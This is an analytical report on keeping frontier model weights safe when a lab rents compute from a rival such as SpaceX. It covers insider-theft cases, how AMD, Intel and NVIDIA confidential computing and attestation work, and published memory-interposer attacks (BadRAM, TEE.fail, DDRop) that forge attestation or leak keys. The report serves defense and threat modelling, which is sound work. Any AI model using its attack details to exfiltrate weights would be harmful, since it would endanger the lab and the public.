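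A stolen copy would also be worth more now. Anthropic kept its Mythos 5 model from general release because of its hacking ability and sold Fable 5, a version with broader filters. The two have identical weights, as ai.rud.is notes, so anyone who copied Fable 5 from a server that answers ordinary customers would have Mythos 5 without the filters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, criticized Anthropic for still taking only ASL-3 precautions and thought it would be extremely bad if someone stole "Model 2", an unreleased model that the company had just disclosed.

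Renting from SpaceX strengthens Habryka's argument. His scenario needed a senior executive willing to give the order, and at SpaceX one man holds more than four-fifths of the votes. It also needed a team that could use the weights, and xAI employs people who train and run such models. Google and Amazon are investors in Anthropic, whereas SpaceX mainly rents computers to it and competes with it.

The best argument against counting SpaceX's staff as attackers is the rent SpaceX would lose, but that argument weakens once either side gives its 90 days' notice. The income at risk then shrinks every week, while the machines may still hold Claude's weights until the last day. A lab should therefore plan to remove its weights early in the notice period. It should also treat a rival host as a possible attacker from the beginning, even if it thinks an attack is unlikely, because it can't add the defenses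 after the relationship has gone wrong.

### What insiders have done

Habryka and Karnofsky argued mostly about theft ordered by leadership. In nearly all the documented cases at technology companies, someone instead misused the access that came with their job.

| Case | Access | Motive | Time until discovery | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google, 2022–2023 | Engineer with access to designs for AI chips and data centers | Starting his own AI company in China | About 19 months | A jury convicted him in January 2026 |
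| Ali Alzabarah and Ahmad Abouammo, Twitter, 2014–2015 | An engineer and a media manager who could look up users' private data | Money and favors from Saudi officials | About six months for Alzabarah | Alzabarah fled; a court gave Abouammo three and a half years |
| David Barksdale, Google, 2010 | Engineer who kept Google's services running | Personal; he knew his victims | Some months | Google fired him |
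| Support agents for Coinbase, 2024–2025 | Customer records on their screens | Bribes | Weeks for the first agents, nearly five months for the full extent | Dismissals, an arrest in India, and costs of up to $400 million |
| Microsoft's engineers in China, until 2025 | Maintenance of Pentagon cloud systems under supervision | No known theft | Does not apply | Microsoft ended the arrangement |
| Paige Thompson, formerly of Amazon, 2019 | None from inside | Unclear; she boasted online and mined cryptocurrency | About four months | A jury convicted her in 2022 |

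Ding's case is the closest to a theft of model weights. Prosecutors said he copied material from Google's files into a notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs, and uploaded those to a personal account, which kept Google's monitoring from detecting the copying. Google became suspicious in December 2023, when he uploaded more files from China, but it searched his earlier activity only after it learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a startup. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at the door of an American office, so Google's door records showed him at work there. A lab that asks its host for door records after an incident could be misled in the same way.

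Alzabarah at Twitter and Barksdale at Google were both site reliability engineers. These engineers keep large computer systems running and often get broad access so that they can fix problems at any hour. Alzabarah didn't need users' private data for his work, but he could open it, and he looked up more than 6,000 accounts, including those of critics of the Saudi government. Western intelligence officials warned Twitter about him, according to The New York Times. Twitter confronted him and sent him home, and he flew to Saudi Arabia the next day. Barksdale read the messages and call records of teenagers he had met through a technology group, and Google learned of it from a complaint. Data center companies need people in this role, and a lab that rents from one will rarely know their names.

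In the Coinbase case, criminals bribed the cryptocurrency exchange's support agents in India instead of breaking into its systems. The agents, many of them at a contractor called TaskUs, supplied the personal details of about 69,000 customers, which the criminals used to impersonate Coinbase and trick people into handing over money. One agent photographed her screen up to 200 times a day and received $200 per picture, according to a lawsuit by customers. Coinbase's security software had no way to record a phone held up to a monitor. Anthropic promises to resist criminal groups but exempts sophisticated insiders, a distinction that is hard to apply when a criminal group can gain an insider's access by bribing one. Bribing a technician who is in debt may be the cheapest way to attack a rented data center.

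Something similar has already happened on a small scale among Anthropic's suppliers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get a key to its models. They didn't get any weights, but they used the models, including Mythos Preview, for purposes outside their assigned work. Mythos Preview was then among Anthropic's most capable models, and the contractors could access it for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and cut off the access within 90 minutes.

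Microsoft's case involved no known theft, but it shows how supervision can fail. For years, engineers in China helped maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. They weren't allowed direct access, so they sent commands to "digital escorts", American workers with security clearances who entered them. ProPublica reported in July 2025 that many escorts lacked the technical knowledge to tell whether a command was harmful. A former Pentagon chief information officer told ProPublica that he probably should have known about the arrangement. Anthropic's requirement that partners control and approve access could fail in the same way if the person who approves a repair can't judge it. A lab also shouldn't assume it knows who services the computers it uses, since the Pentagon didn't fully understand who was servicing its own.

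Thompson wasn't an insider, although accounts of cloud security often call her one. She had left Amazon about three years before she took the data of some 106 million people from the bank Capital One, an Amazon customer. Capital One had set up a firewall incorrectly, and she used it to get temporary passwords. She had written a program to search Amazon's customers for such mistakes. Her old job may have helped her know where to look, but any skilled outsider could have done the same. A lab can prevent such a theft by checking its own settings, without the host's help.

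None of these cases involved executives at a cloud company ordering the theft of a customer's secrets, so they give Habryka's scenario little direct support. The nearest parallel is Amazon's online store. In 2020 The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon employees had used data about independent sellers on the site to develop competing products. Amazon said this would violate its policies. In 2022 it promised the European Commission that it would stop using sellers' nonpublic data to compete with them, though it disputed the Commission's findings. The data was already in Amazon's systems, so employees didn't have to break in to get it. A rival host's staff could drift into similar use of a tenant's data without being ordered to, and much more easily than they could drift into stealing weights. They might start by looking at how much power a tenant's training run draws or how its machines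 exchange data.

Anthropic can fairly reply that weights are harder to steal than the documents Ding took or the information the Coinbase agents photographed. A frontier model may fill several terabytes, and Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold it, so stealing it over the network would take a long time and might set off an alarm. The limit would not slow down a technician who left with a drive, although encryption might make the drive useless to him. The cases therefore give good reason to expect that some of a host's staff will misuse their access, but much less reason to think that they would get the weights.

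### The thefts nobody found

Known cases are a poor guide to the risk, because most came to light when the thief did something conspicuous or somebody talked. Ding appeared before investors. Thompson discussed her theft online until a stranger wrote to Capital One. The Coinbase criminals demanded a ransom of $20 million. Somebody who copied a model's weights for a rival would have no reason to do any of this, and the rival could use the copy in its own research for years. The investigators may not be reliable either. At the network equipment maker Ubiquiti, the thief joined the team investigating his own theft.

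Companies also have good reasons to keep such cases private. Google confirmed Barksdale's dismissal only after the website Gawker had reported it, and then acknowledged that it had fired another engineer for a similar offense. Six known cases would imply sixty thefts in total if one in ten becomes public, or twelve if one in two does. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth, and both could be far off for model weights, which have been worth stealing for only a few years.

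The number of people who could attempt a theft is easier to find out. Habryka and Karnofsky could only guess whether it was closer to 50 or 3,000, because neither had a list. Anthropic could ask SpaceX for a list of everyone who can open a cabinet, use a management controller or approve someone else's access at Colossus, including employees of outside repair firms. If SpaceX refuses or doesn't know, Anthropic should assume the number is large.

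## How encrypted computing hides model weights from the host

Encrypting the weights on the host's disks and network doesn't protect them while the model is running, because the chips need them unencrypted. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) points out that a cloud engineer with access to the hypervisor can then read them from memory. The engineer may not even have to copy the weights, because the encrypted file is already on the host's disks and the key that opens it, typically 32 bytes long, is in the same memory. Anthropic's limit on how fast data can leave its systems wouldn't stop someone from taking a key that small.

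Mathematical methods can compute on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, but they are far too slow for a large model. The practical alternative is confidential computing, which keeps the weights readable only inside a few chips and encrypts any data that leaves them. It also lets the lab check remotely which software a machine is running before sending the decryption key. Engineers call the protected area a trusted execution environment, or TEE. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX each protect a whole virtual machine, so a lab can run ordinary software inside it. NVIDIA's confidential mode extends the protection to the GPU.

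### From power-on to the first answer

Suppose a lab rents a virtual machine on a server with AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs. The host runs the hypervisor, and the lab keeps a key server in its own office. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), by Asad, McClurg and Woodhead of Confidential.ai, a company that builds such systems, explains how the processor helps hide the model's weights from the host. NVIDIA has published much less about the GPU's part. Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University therefore worked out much of it by intercepting the traffic between NVIDIA's software and an H100 GPU, as they report in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025).

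The AMD chip contains a small security processor that starts before the main cores. When the hypervisor requests a new confidential virtual machine, the security processor generates a random key and loads it directly into the memory controller, the circuit that all data passes through on its way to the memory modules. The controller encrypts the virtual machine's data as it leaves the processor, so the data is readable only inside. The hypervisor never holds the key, so it can read the virtual machine's memory only as ciphertext. The chip also encrypts the processor's registers, which hold the values it is working on, each time the virtual machine pauses.

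Encryption alone would still let the hypervisor tamper with data it can't read, because it controls which physical memory the virtual machine gets. For example, it could replace a page with yesterday's copy, undoing a security setting the lab has since changed. AMD's hardware prevents this with a table that records who owns each 4-kilobyte page and the address where it belongs. The hardware checks the table whenever the virtual machine uses its private memory. If the hypervisor has swapped the page, the virtual machine gets an error instead of the wrong data, and should shut down.

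While the hypervisor loads the lab's software, the security processor measures it. For each page it calculates a new digest from the previous one:

*D*ₙ = SHA-384(*D*ₙ₋₁, SHA-384(pageₙ), addressₙ, typeₙ, permissionsₙ)

SHA-384 is a function that turns any input into a 48-byte fingerprint, called a digest. Since each digest depends on the one before, changing a single byte or loading two pages in the wrong order gives a different final digest. The lab calculates the expected digest in advance from its own copy of the software, which works only if its build process produces the same bytes every time. The digest usually covers the firmware, the core of the operating system and the startup files. It doesn't cover programs loaded later from a disk or the network, so the lab has to make the software it does cover check those programs before running them.

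In the next step, attestation, the security processor writes a report of about one kilobyte with the final digest, the firmware versions and settings such as whether debugging is on. It signs the report with a key derived from secrets that AMD fused into the chip during manufacture, and AMD supplies a certificate for checking the signature. The report also has a 64-byte field that the virtual machine can fill with any data. The lab can have it hold a fingerprint of a random number the key server has just sent and a public key the virtual machine has just created. The random number proves that the report is new. Without the public key, a dishonest host could show the lab a genuine report from a protected machine and collect the weights' key on an unprotected one.

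The lab has to check the GPU as well. In confidential mode, the GPU starts only with firmware signed by NVIDIA and blocks most of the host's access to its controls. When Gu and colleagues tried to read all of an H100's control registers, 7.94 percent of the reads returned a nonzero value in normal mode and 0.02 percent in confidential mode. The GPU and the driver inside the virtual machine then establish a shared secret and derive 44 keys from it for different kinds of traffic. The GPU signs its own attestation report, and the lab's software compares the measurements in it with reference values from NVIDIA.

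The key server now decides whether to release the key to the weights. It checks that:

- the certificates lead back to AMD's root certificate, of which the lab should keep its own copy, and AMD hasn't revoked any of them;
- the signature is valid and the digest matches the lab's software;
- debugging is off and the firmware is recent enough;
- the random number and public key are the right ones;
- the GPU has passed its own check.

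A valid signature proves only that a real AMD chip produced the report, and a host could get a valid signature for malicious software too. If every check passes, the server sends the key to the weights, encrypted so that only this virtual machine can decrypt it. If any check fails, the server sends nothing and the file on the host's disk stays unreadable.

The virtual machine reads the encrypted weights from the host's disk and decrypts them in its private memory. The GPU can't reach that memory, so the virtual machine encrypts the weights again with a key it shares with the GPU and places them in a buffer the host can see. The GPU fetches them and decrypts them into a protected region of its own memory. A user's question arrives encrypted and takes the same route, then the GPU calculates the first piece of the answer.

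Sources differ on whether the weights are encrypted in the GPU's memory. *C8s* describes that memory as encrypted, but Gu and colleagues write that code and data must be in plaintext there while the GPU works. Plaintext is the safer assumption for a lab. If it is correct, the secrecy of the weights depends on the GPU's firewall and on how hard it is to probe memory sealed in the same package as the chip.

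*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel's TDX follows the same sequence but divides the work differently. Intel software called the TDX module measures the virtual machine. The processor then protects the measurements with a code that can be checked on the same machine. A second Intel program, the quoting enclave, checks that code and produces a signed "quote" that the lab's key server can verify remotely. The main difference for the lab is that it relies on Intel's module and enclave instead of the firmware of AMD's security processor.

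### Whom the lab still has to trust

With confidential computing, a lab no longer has to trust the hypervisor, the host's operating system or its administrators, but it must still trust the chipmakers. A lab using the server described above relies on AMD and NVIDIA to have designed their chips without back doors, kept their signing keys secret and written sound firmware. On AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors, researchers combined several firmware flaws to extract the secret behind a chip's signing keys, which let them forge attestation reports. A host could use a forged report to get the weights' key from a lab's key server, and the server's records would show a normal start. AMD patched the flaw that gave the researchers initial access. A lab can reduce the remaining risk by refusing to send keys to older chips or those running outdated firmware.

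The lab also has to trust its own software and staff. Attestation proves which program started, but not that the program is safe or that nobody has broken into it since. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* does not cover flawed inference code, applications that record their users' data, or a compromised administrator of the key server. The last of these matters to the dispute between Habryka and Karnofsky over how many people could take Claude's weights. With confidential computing, that number no longer includes SpaceX administrators who can log in to a server, but an Anthropic employee who can change the key server's rules is a major risk.

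The last party on the list is the host, as operator of the building. Asad and colleagues acknowledge that the company running the hypervisor usually also has physical control of the machines. They don't trust this company's software, but they do trust the company not to attack the hardware. A technician who walks off with a drive or a switched-off memory module gets only ciphertext. But the design doesn't protect against a technician who fits a running server with an interposer, a device that sits between a memory module and its slot.

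Confidential computing leaves physical access out of its threat model, which is awkward when the host is a rival such as SpaceX. The omission matters even more on bare metal, where the host has no hypervisor to misuse. There, confidential computing mainly protects against the host's firmware and management controller, and physical access is the most serious remaining threat.

AMD's design excludes three kinds of attack outright:

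- **Cutting off service.** The host can stop a virtual machine or switch off the power at any time. This doesn't expose the weights.
- **Some side channels.** The host can still observe how long operations take and which memory pages the virtual machine uses. On older AMD chips it could also learn about the data by watching how the ciphertext changed. Newer chips can hide the ciphertext, and a lab can refuse to release keys to a machine that doesn't. A slow leak of this kind would never carry a terabyte of weights, but it might carry a 32-byte key.
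- **Invasive physical attacks.** These include tapping the memory connections, disturbing the chip's voltage to cause errors, and opening the chip's package.

Confidential computing also does not stop a competitor from imitating a model by sending it many questions, because the questions arrive through the lab's own service.

### Gaps in NVIDIA's system

Gu and colleagues examined whether data stays protected while moving between the virtual machine and the GPU. They used a server with two AMD processors and eight H100s, but gave the virtual machine only one GPU because their setup didn't support more. They identified six paths that data can take and checked each for leaks or ways to interfere.

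The clearest gap was in the channel through which NVIDIA's driver sends commands to the GPU's control processor. The commands are encrypted, but their metadata, such as sequence numbers and queue positions, is not. A host could use this metadata to follow what the driver is doing and guess some of the commands. The host might also make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands by changing the queue positions. On another path, the time a transfer took revealed whether it was large or small.

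The system for erasing GPU memory had a gap too. The driver signs its erase commands, so a host can't alter them, but the signal that the GPU has finished is unprotected. A host could perhaps fake that signal when the GPU hadn't erased its memory. This would be most useful to a host at the end of a rental, when the lab wants to be sure that no weights are left behind.

None of this gave the researchers a way to read a model's weights. However, they couldn't fully examine the path that carries the weights, because it runs through CUDA, NVIDIA's closed software for programming GPUs. They rated the path's security as unknown, so for now a lab has to rely on NVIDIA's assurances about it. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommended that it also encrypt the exposed information. They tested an H100 with particular software versions, and newer chips may behave differently.

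### What the protection costs

Encryption slows a server down, so a lab short of computing power has a strong incentive to leave it off. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the slowdown on a server with Intel processors and eight NVIDIA Blackwell B200 GPUs. They ran each test twice on the same machine, once with Intel TDX and the GPUs' confidential mode turned on and once with both off.

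| Work | Cost of protection |
|---|---|
| Answering users, one GPU, standard software (Qwen3-8B) | 34–39% less output |
| Answering users, one GPU, patched software (Qwen2.5-72B) | Under 1% in most tests, 6.5% at worst |
| Answering users, four GPUs (MiniMax-M2.7) | 1.5% less output |
| Answering users, eight GPUs (MiniMax-M2.7) | About 3% less output |
| The same, with short answers of 256 tokens | 14% less output |
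| Training, eight GPUs, 16-bit numbers | 11–13% more time per step |
| Training, eight GPUs, 8-bit numbers | 24% more time per step |

Encrypted computing barely slows the GPU's arithmetic, and most of the delay comes from communication. Each instruction the processor sends to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer because it passes through an encrypted channel. In one test, the software sent about 185 instructions for every step of text generation, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a 4.5-millisecond step. Engineers can avoid most of this delay by bundling instructions. They can also stop the GPU from sitting idle while each result travels back to the processor, which was the main problem with the standard software.

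Encryption between GPUs is harder to avoid. It slows NVLink, the fast connection among the GPUs in a server, by roughly 10 to 18 percent. The GPUs exchange the most data while they read a user's question, so the slowdown is proportionally larger when the answer is short. Training slows down more because it requires the GPUs to exchange data constantly.

Asad and Grunseid also work for Confidential.ai, which benefits if the slowdown looks small. But they published the bad results along with the good ones, and NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* likewise reports up to 98 percent of normal speed, though NVIDIA has a commercial interest too.

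If Anthropic ran protected inference on everything it rents from SpaceX for $3.1 billion a month, a 3 percent loss with well-configured software would cost it about $93 million a month, compared with about $1.1 billion for a 35 percent loss with badly configured software.

The benchmark doesn't show how much protection would slow a big training run. Such a run connects thousands of servers, whose network cards normally read and write GPU memory directly. Confidential mode blocks this direct access, so data has to go through the processors and their encrypted buffers at both ends. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure the resulting delay. A newer standard would restore direct access by letting network cards and GPUs join the protected area, but their system lacked the necessary hardware and software support.

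Inference depends less on these connections if the whole model fits on one server. Eight B200s have about 1.46 terabytes of usable memory, enough for a model with a trillion one-byte weights. Eight H100s have only 0.64 terabytes, so a lab would have to split the same model across servers. Loading the model is also slower, at no more than about 10 gigabytes per second for each GPU, but a terabyte spread over eight B200s should still load in under a minute.

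### Which rented chips offer it

A lab can't assume that its host's GPUs support all of this, even if they come from NVIDIA.

| Hardware | Protection | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| One H100 or H200 | Encrypted link to the processor; attestation | Too small for the largest models |
| Server with eight H100s or H200s | The same, for all eight | Traffic between the GPUs isn't encrypted |
| Server with eight B200s or B300s | Encrypted NVLink as well | No direct transfers between network cards and GPU memory in the benchmark |
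| Racks of GB200s or GB300s | Conflicting statements | The Grace processor |
| Vera Rubin racks | The whole rack, according to NVIDIA | Very new |
| Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium | Outside NVIDIA's system | Their makers would have to show it separately |

The protection depends on software as well as the chip. For eight H100s, NVIDIA requires driver version 570 or later and a setting called Protected PCIe. Gu and colleagues report that this setting leaves NVLink unencrypted for speed, so someone who could tap the connections inside the server might read data passing between GPUs. NVIDIA's release notes for driver version 580 list only single-GPU protection for Blackwell chips. Asad and Grunseid used version 595 for their tests with eight.

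GB200 and GB300 racks combine Blackwell GPUs with NVIDIA's Grace processor. The GPU's confidential mode needs a processor that can protect a virtual machine, and sources conflict on whether Grace can. According to a reply in *Does the Grace CPU support Arm CCA?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, NVIDIA finalized Grace's design before Arm, whose technology it uses, had finished its standard for confidential computing. But a reply in another thread, *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, says that among Grace-Blackwell chips, only the small GB10 lacks support. The server maker Supermicro also advertises confidential computing for GB300 racks in *Secure AI*.

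NVIDIA's marketing for its next generation suggests that the Grace racks have at least some gap in their protection. According to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*, NVIDIA calls Vera Rubin the "first rack-scale Trusted Execution Environment" and credits the new Vera processor. A lab offered GB200s or GB300s should ask for attestation reports from the actual machines, covering both the processor and the GPUs, before it puts any weights on them.

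This is a practical problem at Colossus. Musk said in July 2025 that Colossus 1 had 230,000 GPUs, including 30,000 GB200s, and that Colossus 2 would start with GB200s and GB300s. Most of the other GPUs in Colossus 1 were H100s and H200s. If Anthropic's share reflects that mix, many of its chips don't encrypt traffic among themselves, and most of the rest come with the Grace processor. Anthropic may not be renting any servers like the eight-GPU B200 server in the benchmark, which has the best-documented protection.

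AMD's and Intel's designs protect virtual machines, which has been a further difficulty for bare-metal tenants. A lab can get around this by running its own hypervisor on the rented machine. In October 2026, NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal, which is meant to let frontier developers run sensitive work on dedicated servers owned by other companies, Jiemian News reported. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes it as a way for these developers to expand securely across other companies' infrastructure. Anthropic moved into Colossus five months before the launch, so any use of Confidential Bare Metal there would have to be added to the original arrangement.

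A lab that rents Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, as Anthropic does, can't rely on any of the results for NVIDIA's chips. It should ask whether the chip signs its own attestation report, whether the links to the processor and to other chips are encrypted, and whether independent researchers have tested them. Even if the answers are good, the lab would be relying on the host's word about its own chip, because Google designs the TPUs and Amazon designs Trainium. The same applies to Amazon's Nitro system, which keeps Amazon's operators out of customers' machines. This problem doesn't arise at Colossus, because SpaceX doesn't make NVIDIA's GPUs or sign their attestation reports.

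### What labs have published about using it

Anthropic has studied the technique since at least June 2025, when it published the white paper *Confidential Inference Systems* with Irregular, then called Pattern Labs. The paper sets out design principles and security risks. The aim, according to Irregular, is to protect both the weights and the privacy of users' data. The paper doesn't commit Anthropic to using the technique on any particular host's machines, and a customer can't tell from it whether the copy of Claude answering a question is running inside a TEE.

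Google offers Gemini models on Blackwell servers in its customers' own buildings, where confidential computing is supposed to protect the model's code from the customer and the customer's questions from outsiders, IT-Online reported. The customer physically controls the servers, much as SpaceX does at Colossus. NVIDIA has published a general design for the same purpose and says that the lab "retains exclusive control of model weights" on the customer's premises. That claim is stronger than NVIDIA's own threat model supports, because the threat model excludes physical attacks.

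Cohere, a lab that sells mainly to businesses, documents its system in more detail. Its *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that the Model Vault Encrypted service runs in a confidential virtual machine and uses an Intel service to check the attestation reports. Cohere's *Security Model* states the goal that no other party involved, including Cohere, can read a customer's questions or the answers. This goal concerns users' privacy, but the same barriers would also make it harder for the host to read the weights.

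Labs may also want fixed rules about which machines can receive a key. In September 2026, the security company OPAQUE proposed the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard that ties a model's weights to approved hardware. The standard's public demonstration used made-up attestation evidence instead of reports from real chips, according to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026).

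Customers' demand for privacy may do more to spread confidential computing than labs' fear of theft. An essay on LessWrong, *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, gives about a 70 percent chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch services that use it by mid-2027. The essay argues that the same protections would then guard both users' questions and the model weights. Anthropic has agreements with SpaceX that run into 2029, so it may have to decide well before they end whether such a service can run on SpaceX's machines.

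## What a host with physical access can still do

Confidential computing is designed to protect data from the host's software, but its designers assume that nobody tampers with a running machine. Between December 2024 and September 2026, academic researchers published five attacks that exploit this assumption, each using about $1,000 of equipment or less. Four use an interposer, a device that a host's technician could fit between a memory module and its slot during an ordinary repair.

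### Five attacks on encrypted memory

The processor encrypts data before sending it to the memory modules, but it doesn't control the modules or the wiring to them. BadRAM, the earliest of the five attacks, uses a memory module that reports a false size, according to SecurityWeek's *BadRAM Attack Uses $10 Equipment to Break AMD Processor Protections*. The processor then has two addresses for the same place in memory, and the host can use the second to bypass AMD's table of who owns each page. The attacker needs access to the module only once, according to De Meulemeester and Wilke's *BadRAM* (2025). If the manufacturer left the module's settings unlocked, an administrator could carry out the attack through software, according to Security Boulevard's *AMD Chip VM Memory Protections Broken by BadRAM* (2024). AMD responded by adding a check for duplicate addresses when the machine starts.

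Battering RAM gets past that check by creating the duplicate addresses only after startup. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where several of the attack's inventors work, says the device costs less than 50 euros. The attack works on AMD's SEV-SNP and on Intel's SGX, an older design that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine.

WireTap and TEE.fail only observe memory traffic. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reported that WireTap's inventors used second-hand electronics to steal the key an SGX machine uses to prove that it is genuine. WireTap and Battering RAM both require DDR4, an older type of memory. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, showed that traffic can also be observed on DDR5, which newer servers use. The team built its equipment for less than $1,000, though earlier researchers had put the cost at about $170,000.

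The latest attack drops selected writes to memory, so the processor later reads old data as if it were new. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) reports that someone can install the attack's interposer in minutes and do the rest through software. Earlier DDR5 interposers slowed the memory, which a tenant might have noticed, but this one runs at full speed.

| Attack | Hardware tested | Physical access | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained |
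|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM, December 2024 | AMD SEV-SNP | Once, to a memory module | About $10 | False attestation reports |
| Battering RAM, September 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | Brief, to install an interposer | Under €50 | Protected data on Intel; false attestation on AMD |
| WireTap, October 2025 | Intel SGX, with DDR4 | An interposer with recording equipment attached | Under $1,000 | The machine's attestation key |
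| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | An interposer with recording equipment attached | Under $1,000 | Intel's attestation key; signing keys from inside an AMD virtual machine |
| DDRop, September 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | One visit of a few minutes | $159 | False attestation and readable memory on Intel TDX; interference with AMD virtual machines |

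These prices would fit within the $1,000 budget that RAND assumes for an amateur, but they don't include the expertise needed to build the devices. Specialists from three universities and Google worked on DDRop. They have since published their designs, so the next attacker will need less skill.

None of the teams stole a frontier model's weights or tested NVIDIA's Grace processor, which controls the GB200s at Colossus. Grace's memory is soldered in place, so a device made for a memory slot wouldn't fit. However, it is unclear whether Grace supports confidential computing.

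### Why encrypted memory leaks

AMD's and Intel's server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. Suppose a program stores either "yes" or "no" at one address. Someone watching the memory traffic can't decrypt the answer, but they see one ciphertext for "yes" and another for "no". Once they learn which is which, perhaps by entering an answer themselves, they can read every later answer.

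The same weakness can expose a secret key. A program that signs a message often works through its key a few bits at a time, using each group of bits to choose which number to fetch from a small table. With four-bit groups, the table has 16 entries, and a 256-bit key requires 64 fetches. An observer who recognizes the ciphertext of each entry can tell which entries the program fetched and piece the key together. Chuang and colleagues recovered an Intel attestation key this way from a single signature. They also extracted signing keys from a program inside an AMD virtual machine. AMD's newest processors hide ciphertext from the hypervisor, but an attacker can still read it directly from the wires.

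This would be a poor way to copy the weights themselves, because an observer can recognize only values they have seen before. But a host that already has the encrypted file needs only the key to decrypt it.

### How one machine can expose the whole fleet

A lab's key server can't directly inspect the machine requesting the key to the weights, so it relies on a signed attestation report. With a stolen attestation key, a host can sign a report for an unprotected machine that passes all the server's checks and contains the host's own public key. The server then encrypts the key to the weights with that public key, so the host can decrypt it and run the model on any computer.

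The host could do this without touching a server that the lab rents. It could take the attestation key from any suitable Intel server it owns, in a room tenants never enter, and install whatever software it needs on that server. SpaceX runs its own machines alongside Anthropic's at Colossus II. If Anthropic's key server accepted a report from any up-to-date Intel processor, perfect security around Anthropic's racks wouldn't prevent the theft.

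The GPU's separate attestation doesn't necessarily stop it either. Chuang and colleagues presented a report from an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer as their own, and the applications they tested accepted it. They then ran the work without any protection.

Attestation can also fail without a stolen key, because it identifies the software a machine runs but not the machine's location. An attacker can therefore divert a connection from the intended server to a compromised one running the same software. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented such attacks, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). Affected systems include the one Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately.

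AMD's attestation keys are harder to steal by watching memory than Intel's, because Intel keeps its keys in main memory and AMD doesn't. But XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes an attack on SEV-SNP that requires no physical access. It misdirects the security processor's memory traffic during startup, so that important protections never take effect. A malicious hypervisor can then read a confidential virtual machine's memory or forge its attestation reports. A lab that runs its own hypervisor on bare metal avoids part of this danger, but the host could still forge a report on another machine.

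### What a guarded data center is worth

The chipmakers accept these results but don't consider physical attacks their problem to solve. AMD wrote in its response to TEE.fail, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), that it planned no mitigations because "physical vector attacks are out of scope for AMD SEV-SNP". A month earlier, it gave the same reason for not fixing Battering RAM in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025). In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel acknowledges that the attack extends to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and to Xeon 6, but says that this doesn't change its earlier position.

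The chipmakers' position makes sense if the data center's owner is trustworthy. Many of the systems that Chuang and colleagues broke belong to blockchain networks, which anyone can join with a computer at home. Moving those computers into a guarded building would keep most attackers out. But the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) objected in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The chipmakers did publish their exclusions, but Schneier has a point about what customers expect, since the industry sells the technology as protection from the cloud provider.

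At Colossus, the guards work for SpaceX. They protect Anthropic from burglars about as well as Anthropic's own guards would. They protect it less well from a bribed technician, who has a badge and a reason to open the server, though SpaceX would also want to catch that person and could require two people for every repair. If SpaceX's management ordered the theft, the guards would offer no protection, because management could tell them to let the team in. De Meulemeester and colleagues add that a government could compel even an honest host to give it access.

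Confidential computing still keeps out administrators who can log in but have no physical access. If the lab and the host have patched the software flaws, a thief needs physical access to a suitable server and control of its software. A host can easily get both, which is why Chuang and colleagues advise users to "ensure they trust their cloud". A lab that rents from a rival can't follow that advice, so it needs other defenses.

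### Deciding which machines may receive a key

The defense with the least overhead is to send keys only to particular processors. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that the organization in charge of a machine sign a certificate for its processor's unique identification number. The key server compares this certificate with the attestation report, which takes about five extra milliseconds. An attestation key stolen from another processor fails the check, because the chipmaker's certificate ties that key to the processor it came from.

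Sakurai assumes that attackers can't physically reach the endorsed machines. If SpaceX signed the certificates, Anthropic would learn only that SpaceX had the machines, which is the reason for concern. Intel's ownership endorsements and AMD's special keys for cloud companies have the same limitation.

The design works better if the lab issues these certificates itself, as any organization can. Anthropic could certify only processors in servers that its own staff had inspected. SpaceX could then no longer use a server from another room and would have to tamper with one on Anthropic's list. Anthropic should list the GPUs too, since an attacker may use a report from a GPU elsewhere.

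The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organizations, goes further by recording where each processor is. Members witness the machines in person, attach tamper-evident radio tags, and vote on additions to a shared registry. Sakurai considers this costly, but outsiders might trust such a registry more than a list kept by the lab or the host alone.

### Seals, guards and cameras

A list of approved machines is useful only if nobody alters the machines after inspection. Banks keep their most valuable keys in hardware security modules, small computers that erase the keys if someone opens the case. A lab could put its key server in such a module, but the rented server still needs the key to the weights while it works. Ordinary servers don't erase their keys when opened, and they have to open easily for repairs. *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026) describes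 physical protection built into the silicon, but only for AMD's Versal chips, a different product line from its server processors.

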